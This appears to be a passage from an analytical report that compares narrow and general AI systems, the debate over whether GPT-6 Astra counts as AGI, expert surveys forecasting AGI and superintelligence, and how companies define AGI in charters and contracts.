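OpenAI then tried o3, a later general model, on the same problems with the same limit of 50 submissions but none of the hand-written strategies. It scored 396, enough for a gold medal. Like good programmers, o3 wrote a slow but simple solution and checked its fast solution against it, a technique it had adopted on its own. Within months, a better general model had thus made the specialised procedure unnecessary. However, o3 had also had more training than o1, so the result does not show that specialising was useless at the time.

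In July 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of gold. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the systems took up to three days on a single problem, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

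A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's time limits, and scored 35, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind's model had some extra mathematical training, so it was not purely a general system, but it was much closer to a chatbot than to AlphaProof.

By 2026 general models were doing research. For more than a decade, the best result on gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this bound to 240. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a general model released in September 2026, reports that the model helped reduce it to 186.

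### Where specialists still lead

Specialised systems have remained most competitive where the task is fixed and the data are unlike text. GenCast, a weather model that DeepMind published in December 2024, was trained on 40 years of weather records and only forecasts weather. It beat the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. A chatbot can hardly compete, because a global forecast starts from temperature, wind and humidity at about a million points. A chatbot asked about tomorrow's weather should look up a forecast from a specialised system.

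Even here, some developers have begun to build broader models first. Microsoft trained Aurora (2025) on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then tuned it for particular kinds of forecast. It beat conventional models on 86% of measures for ocean waves and 74% for air pollution.

Specialised systems can also be very small. *Less is More* (2025), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, describes a network with only 7 million parameters that scored 45% on the abstract visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Several general models with more than 10,000 times as many parameters did worse. Astra has since overtaken it, scoring 98.5% on the same series.

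On the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, specialised systems have come close to the best general models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in an annual contest rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Astra, a general model, scored 95.0%, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. The winning programs can run offline, so someone with one well-defined job might well prefer one even if it made a few more mistakes.

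### Narrow products made from general models

Med-PaLM 2 and o1-ioi were specialists made from general models. Google made Med-PaLM 2 from PaLM 2, and OpenAI made o1-ioi from o1. Companies now make many narrow products this way. A developer first trains a large model on text from many subjects. It can then train the model further on examples from one field, such as medical questions with good answers, which takes far less data than starting from nothing. Alternatively, a customer can leave the model unchanged and add instructions, documents and software for a particular job. Cognition, for example, put Astra into its coding agent Devin the day the model was released.

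In these cases the general system came before the narrow one, which reverses the order of the ladder. This undermines the idea that narrow AI is an early stage that developers leave behind, but it does not refute the claim that narrow systems arrived first, since chess programs existed decades before chatbots. Building narrow products on general models also makes the term "narrow" harder to apply. A legal assistant built this way can often still write a limerick unless its maker has blocked it, so a narrow product can contain a general model.

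Specialising a general model can also stop being worthwhile. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that his staff painstakingly wrote "skills", instructions that show a model how to do particular jobs at OpenAI. He says some of these now make Astra perform worse because it finds better ways by itself, and he compares the skills to training wheels. Brockman has a product to sell, but o3's success without hand-written contest strategies supports his claim.

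Brockman expects something similar to happen to the software that connects AI to other programs. For the past two years, engineers have had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted a model to use. A model that can work from the screen with a mouse and keyboard can, in principle, use any program that people can.

### Uneven results in 2026

General models can now do some things that no expert has managed, but they often perform worse than ordinary staff. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The question was whether every bounded linear operator (loosely, every well-behaved transformation) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. An internal model proved that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample, and computer proof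 checkers accepted a formal version of the proof.

Two weeks earlier, Epoch AI had published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The group gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, an update of OpenAI's September model, averaged 65%. The two models score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index, so the index did not reflect a difference that would matter to an employer.

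Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but on research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

One likely reason for the contrast is that proofs are easy to check. A developer can generate thousands of attempts at a proof, keep those that pass, and train the model on them. This is much harder with a research report, because someone has to judge whether its main finding is the right one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, likewise suspected that the model would do best where answers can be verified and have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

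General models have also started to control robots. The testing company Artificial Analysis had language models operate a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 70%. That is impressive breadth for a language model, but a robot that failed this often would be of little use in a kitchen or a warehouse.

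Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a broader test, a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. Human judges compare each AI result with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark appeared. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, or about 39 of the 240 projects, according to the technology site The Decoder.

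This figure predates Astra and is probably too low for the best models. But even a high score would not mean AI could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An architect also has to find out what a client wants, notice when the client has changed their mind, and deal with the planning office.

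### Did AGI arrive with GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Axios reports that Brockman told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He was less definite in an interview with Stratechery recorded before the release, where he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

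On September 6, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports Huang's statement that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips. Fortune had covered similar remarks by Huang about AGI in March. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Both companies therefore stood to gain from the claim, which is a good reason to look for evidence elsewhere but does not make the claim false.

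Neither man said what he meant by AGI. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) therefore compared the evidence with tests that researchers have proposed, and noted that none of them is generally accepted. Some of these tests would need a robot, such as the Wozniak coffee test, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee. For other tests, the Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. One of these was Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

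The Society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof and that Astra formalised and verified it.

#### The ARC-AGI-3 scores

Much of the excitement came from Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The benchmark's makers tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game. Scores depend on whether a player finishes and how few actions the player needs.

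ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
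|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI advertised Astra's 99.9% score, but Constantin (2026) argues in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the harness deserves the credit. This is only partly right, because the same model played with and without the harness, which cannot play a game itself. The harness provides memory. Astra did well at every level of effort with it, but fell far behind without it, even at maximum effort.

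The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with humans, because people remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, adds that people use notebooks and calculators, and that it isn't obvious why a machine should do without its tools. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, because every model gets the same help. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which Astra did not do. A specialised program from Tufa Labs scored 72.56% in a separate competition on ARC-AGI-3, so whether Astra or the specialist looks better depends on the harness.

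With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that it can learn some unfamiliar tasks at least as efficiently as people do. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games are one small family of tasks with fixed rules and clear endings.

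#### OpenAI's own definition

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically ...". Even a system that did office work perfectly might not meet this standard, because much paid work is physical, such as nursing, building and cooking.

The evidence for office work is incomplete. The business news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. OpenAI reported 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which both involve computer work, but these scores are hard to interpret without human scores on the same tasks. Epoch AI's study uses a human standard, and even the later GPT-6.2 version met it on none of the tasks. One research group's work covers only a small sample of the economy, but that study and the robot results together make it unlikely that Astra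 met the charter's definition in September.

Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the definition also contains a value judgement. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If nurses' pay doubled, nursing would make up a larger share of economically valuable work, and Astra would be further from AGI without having changed.

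#### Easier and harder standards

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester judges that Astra just crosses the threshold for the first stage, "competent AGI". Forrester's criteria are self-learning, collaboration and tool-building. It had published them in August 2025, which is better than choosing a standard after seeing the results.

But that stage only requires a system to act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system that did no more than that would be narrow AI by most definitions. As evidence of tool-building, Forrester also cites software that Astra wrote for itself during the games. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote the software in a separate set-up that let it run code, not in the tests that produced the two famous scores.

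Marcus uses a much harder standard. In late 2024 he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten tasks, and they regard success at eight as strong evidence of general intelligence. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that to his knowledge no AI had succeeded at any of them. Forrester replies that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The complaint is reasonable, since the list includes writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries, which very few people can do.

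Marcus's count may also have quickly become outdated. One of the tasks is to turn written proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. OpenAI used Astra to do this for its proposed Navier–Stokes proof, although the bet requires it for arbitrary proofs. Another task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and ARC-AGI-3 tests a simple version of that skill.

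Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such failures would disqualify Astra as general AI only under definitions that require a machine to match people at everything.

Long-term memory, for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave earlier models no points, is a more serious gap. Forrester observes that what Astra learns in a game disappears when the session ends. OpenAI lets Astra keep searchable notes during long programming jobs, and Brockman considers it a detail whether memory sits in notes or inside the network. For many jobs he may be right, since a colleague who keeps perfect notes can manage without much memory, provided the lesson can be written down.

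| Definition of AGI | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Broad ability at any level of skill (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes, but so did the language models of 2023 |
| "Competent AGI" (Forrester) | Yes, by Forrester's assessment |
| Median human level on most cognitive tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | Plausible, but no suitable set of tests exists |
| Any human skill, learned as efficiently as a person learns it (ARC Prize) | Shown only for one family of games |
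| All the abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No published score; long-term memory is the likeliest gap |
| Better than humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Probably not |
| Eight of ten hard tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | No |

Depending on the definition, AGI arrived years before Astra, arrived with it, or has yet to arrive. Using Astra to date the middle stage of the sequence therefore requires first choosing a definition, and neither Brockman nor Huang chose one.

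### Past systems and necessary order

Med-PaLM 2 alone refutes the idea that developers must always start with narrow systems and broaden them.

The historical record cannot show that developers had to build narrow AI before general language models. They did build it first, and the transformer came from work on narrow AI. But someone might have invented the transformer for another purpose, or reached general models without it. The success of many companies on the same path adds little evidence that it was necessary, because they read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and buy the same chips.

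Past systems provide even less evidence about the step from AGI to superintelligence, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence. The closest precedent is in mathematics, where AI went from just missing an olympiad gold medal to settling a decades-old research problem in less than two and a half years, while the best general models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. AI evidently could become expert in one field before it was competent in all the others. Law and management may not follow the same course, because the results of a decision such as a merger can take years to appear, whereas a proof checker can reject a faulty proof immediately.

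## Surveys and forecasts

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so researchers can't measure how long after AGI one would arrive and have asked experts to guess instead. They asked for dates in most of these surveys and about order in very few, so the answers are more useful for claims about timing than for claims about order.

### From human level to superintelligence

The best-known estimate of the interval comes from a questionnaire conducted in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead of AGI because they didn't want respondents to associate their questions with a particular camp. They defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of existing by 2040.

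Assuming that HLMI would exist at some point, respondents then estimated how likely it was that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point, and within 30 years.

| Group | Replies | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
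| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 10% | 75% |

Müller and Bostrom write in their summary that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. That is true of the whole sample, but the most cited authors gave it no more than a 50% chance. People from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reasonably objects that such people may be predisposed to expect HLMI early, and the table suggests that they also expected superintelligence to follow it sooner than others did.

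Müller and Bostrom's survey cannot show that superintelligence will come after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because the wording of the question already placed them in that order. Respondents had no way to say that they expected superintelligence to come from a network of lesser systems, or that they thought the human level was an arbitrary point. Nearly 18% of respondents had said that no research method would ever contribute to HLMI, but they too had to assume that it would exist. Müller and Bostrom themselves doubted whether anyone can compare intelligence as "more" or "less" along a single dimension.

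The answers give some evidence on whether human-level AI would be a distinct stage. Someone who expected the first HLMI to be far above human level already would have put the chance of superintelligence within two years near 100%. The average answer was 19%, so at most a fifth of respondents can have given 95% or more. Most expected a real interval between HLMI and superintelligence. But they answered before modern language models existed, and the questionnaire had just asked them to picture a machine about as good as a typical worker.

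The computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) directly when superintelligence would arrive, and offered four answers: within 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, or never. The question didn't assume a human-level stage, but it covered only one milestone, so the answers can't show whether respondents expected human-level AI or superintelligence to come first.

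### Every task or every occupation

Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts have run a series of larger surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first, kept the term HLMI but made its definition much stricter, requiring machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task. The researchers wanted to capture what people mean by "general AI" as opposed to narrow AI.

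For the 2023 round, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. It asked some of them when HLMI would be feasible and others about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts were a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

The two forecasts are 69 years apart, although they describe nearly the same thing. A bookkeeper's job consists of tasks such as matching payments to invoices, chasing late payers and explaining the accounts to the owner. Machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could do all of these. They could also decide which to do next, since that is a task too. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI.

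*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models, attributes the later date for occupations to economic deployment, which takes time even when the technology is ready. But the survey asked when occupations would become automatable, not when employers would automate them. A likelier explanation is that respondents pictured something short and self-contained when they read "task", and a whole job, with its interruptions and judgement calls, when they read "occupation".

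Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The result shows that the respondents, as a group, had no stable date for a single event called human-level AI, not that AGI will arrive in two steps 69 years apart. A writer who marks AGI on a timeline at 2047 could cite the same survey to put it at 2116.

The forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each of the 1,714 answers about HLMI and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50% chance in 2047. Its later analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and looked at the median expert, who gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 at 1% or less.

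### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes its aim as replacing "vague claims about concepts like AGI" with questions whose answers can later be checked, such as when self-driving cars will make 20% of American ride-hailing trips. The panel includes scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters (generalists with unusually good records of prediction).

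The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in April and May 2026. Its summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the summary gives a second definition, which requires the system to beat top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

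The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of existing before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Someone who held exactly these views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (50% of 80%) and a 50% chance by the late 2050s, although the institute wrote in its heading that experts expect AGI by 2050.

The institute asked whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, not whether AGI would exist. An expert might believe that AGI has arrived and still expect most colleagues to deny it, as the quarrel over GPT-6 Astra showed. An earlier question had the same form, and the institute had to reword its report after critics noticed that the report presented guesses about other panellists' opinions as probabilities of events.

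The summary has no forecast for superintelligence. The closest it comes is a scale of technological importance, on which experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching the highest level, comparable to the rise of humans, by 2040. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded that most forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

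Another recent pilot study, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), asked forecasters about the speed of progress, which affects how long any human-level stage would last. They estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting said 20% and superforecasters said 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. These scenarios were defined by AI's skill at research, and forecasters did not have to assume that AGI came first.

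A smaller group expects much faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect that an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary will arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

### How the definition moves the date

Sarma and colleagues call AGI "a family of related concepts" and argue that much of the disagreement about when it will arrive comes from people forecasting different things. They distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is widely used and when it affects society. After American factories first adopted electricity, large productivity gains took two to four decades to appear. If AI spread as slowly, a forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

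The dates given in the surveys and on the forecasting site Metaculus vary widely. The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers.

| Asked | Milestone | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2019 | Every or almost every task people can do | 2060 |
| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
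| 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Early 2026 | Metaculus's own criteria, easier than most definitions | About 2033 |
| April–May 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, at the 90th percentile | 2050, if before 2100 |

Differences in definition don't explain all the variation in forecasts. Metaculus's forecast was about 2070 in 2020 and moved 37 years earlier in about six years. AI Impacts asked nearly the same questions in its 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the date for high-level machine intelligence still moved from 2060 to 2047. In the 2019 survey, people who had also answered in 2016 moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076, though there were too few of them to rule out chance.

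Sarma and colleagues also mention an old suspicion that forecasters always place AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they are asked. The dates in the table only partly fit this pattern. The interval was about 27 years in 2012–13, 41 in 2019, and 24 in both 2023 (for tasks) and 2026. It was the same in 2023 and 2026 even though AI improved a lot between the two surveys. The 2026 definition also covers only non-physical work, which should have made the date earlier.

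### Current methods and the field's aims

AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. According to TechSpot, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and only slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. The survey is also old for this field, since the panel worked on its report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before general language models won gold at the mathematical olympiad. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic,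 but fewer would probably say so now. The result on scaling may be less dated, since Genewein and colleagues reported a similar consensus in 2026.

The survey also asked about priorities. A forum post by Teun van der Weij reports that 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit of AGI. Researchers who chose the first option might still hope for AGI eventually, but the result suggests that not everyone who works on AI is trying to build the next category up. It is weaker evidence of where AI is heading, because most respondents were academics and companies build the largest models.

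### How earlier forecasts fared

No one can yet check a forecast of superintelligence, but many forecasts of smaller milestones have reached their predicted dates. The 2016 survey asked 352 experts to forecast 32 such milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the results after ChatGPT's release and judged that the experts had been "just right" overall.

More recent forecasts have tended to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, a writer who had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, also underestimated progress. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a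 set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

The comparison is a little unfair to cautious forecasters, because in October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but could hardly have proved too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a completed year and shows more accurate forecasts. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On another test, Cybench, forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They predicted the economy better than the benchmarks, which is a problem for anyone who defines AGI by economic work but uses test scores to predict when it will arrive.

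The least accurate forecast was in mathematics. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In the next round, in December 2024, the median answer from over 1,000 researchers was about 2054. Yet Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

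The 2023 estimate was also odd when it was made. Respondents put the mathematical feat 27 years away, in 2050, three years after the same survey's date for machines that do every task better than people, though such machines should be able to perform the feat. If the September solution holds up, the feat came first, because two months later the best models still could not meet Epoch AI's standard for its own staff on a single task.

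## What developers and campaigners say they want built

AI companies state their goals in charters, open letters and contracts. If the shared-endpoint claim is right, these documents should describe the final system in similar terms. Public statements alone are weak evidence, since they are easy to make and can attract investors, staff and customers. Contracts are better evidence because a careless definition can be very expensive.

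### AGI as a goal or a waypoint

OpenAI's 2018 charter treats AGI as the goal. It uses the term twelve times and never mentions superintelligence. In it, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise makes sense only if the competition more or less ends once one team builds AGI.

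In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. TechRepublic's *Mark Zuckerberg* describes superintelligence as OpenAI's primary goal for that year. AGI had become a step towards superintelligence, but OpenAI kept using the term. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, used it only twice and wrote mostly about who should hold power over AI, a change of emphasis that heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) also describes. Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, used the term six times and listed three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth.

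The first of these is a system for a single occupation, AI research. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expect that within a few years AI's work on AI research will determine the pace of progress. They think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, alongside its staff, by March 2028. This resembles the route to superintelligence in which automated research matters more than AGI.

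The Chinese technology company Alibaba follows the sequence most closely. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective in February 2025. By September he was describing AGI as only the starting point and a self-improving superintelligence as the final goal. Alibaba and OpenAI both moved their goal from AGI to superintelligence that year, though neither had yet announced that it had reached AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI.

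Google DeepMind's mission is to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, with no mention of AGI or superintelligence. But Genewein and colleagues at the company treat AGI as a step toward superintelligence.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in 2024. The company announced a safe superintelligence as its only planned product, without general AI as an intermediate goal. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever described this superintelligence as a system that could learn any job quickly, rather than one that could already do every job when released.

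Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a news article from late 2025. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. One copy would easily meet Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI, and millions that worked well together might also meet their standard for superintelligence. Amodei's target may therefore span two of the three categories, although he uses neither name for it.

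### When the definition of AGI was worth money

For several years, the meaning of "AGI" affected what Microsoft could do with OpenAI's technology, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to that technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies".

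The charter's definition was too vague for this purpose, because two companies could argue for years about whether a system outperformed people at "most" valuable work. According to documents that the news site The Information reported on in December 2024, under a later agreement OpenAI would have AGI once it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

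This test is easier to apply, but it measures earning power instead of generality. A program that could only trade shares would pass if it could earn enough. A system that matched people at every task might fail if competition from equally good systems kept prices and profits low.

The two companies also had opposite interests in when AGI arrived, because its arrival would end Microsoft's rights and leave OpenAI freer. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

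*OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column in The Daily Star, compares this trigger with those in other contracts. Catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters, increasingly use triggers such as the wind speed at a particular place. When one drug company buys another, later payments may depend on whether a regulator approves a drug by a fixed date. Appointing a panel settled who would decide whether AGI had been reached, but AGI was still harder to observe than a wind speed.

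The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. The table compares the announcements by OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2026).

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Until 2032; non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, at the same percentage, with a cap on the total |
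| Cloud sales of OpenAI's models to software developers | Through Microsoft's Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers | Through any provider |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

The April announcement does not mention AGI and describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this wording that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed this when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to a report of the press briefing quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

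Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel. If the panel had agreed, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts at 20%. By September 2026, Brockman could welcome journalists to "the AGI era" without changing what either company owed the other. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman may well have been sincere, but his claim is weaker evidence than a formal declaration would have been a year earlier, when Microsoft would have had a strong financial reason to challenge it.

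### Superintelligence with an adjective

The October 2025 terms also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI without OpenAI. Nine days after OpenAI announced them, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, launched a "superintelligence team". Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted this as an attempt to catch up in the race to build AGI. But Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) rejected the idea of such a race and described a different target.

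Suleyman uses AGI to mean AI that matches people at all tasks, and superintelligence to mean AI that goes far beyond them. He does not want to build unlimited superintelligence, because nobody has given him a reassuring answer about how to control a system that keeps getting smarter. His "humanist superintelligence" would have limited autonomy and would "tend towards the domain specific". In an interview carried by LexisNexis, he gave the examples of AI that improves battery storage or develops new molecules, and said that such specialised systems could be superhuman while posing "virtually no existential risk whatsoever".

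These would be specialised superhuman systems, closer to AlphaFold than to a superintelligence in the usual sense. Suleyman expects his leading example, "medical superintelligence", to have "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics", which would be extremely useful but not superhuman, even at diagnosis.

He does have evidence of superhuman results on one test. Microsoft's program MAI-DxO solved 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20%. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they had to work without colleagues or reference books. MAI-DxO is also only partly a narrow system. It is an "orchestrator", software that directs a language model through the steps of a diagnosis, and it got its best score with OpenAI's general model o3.

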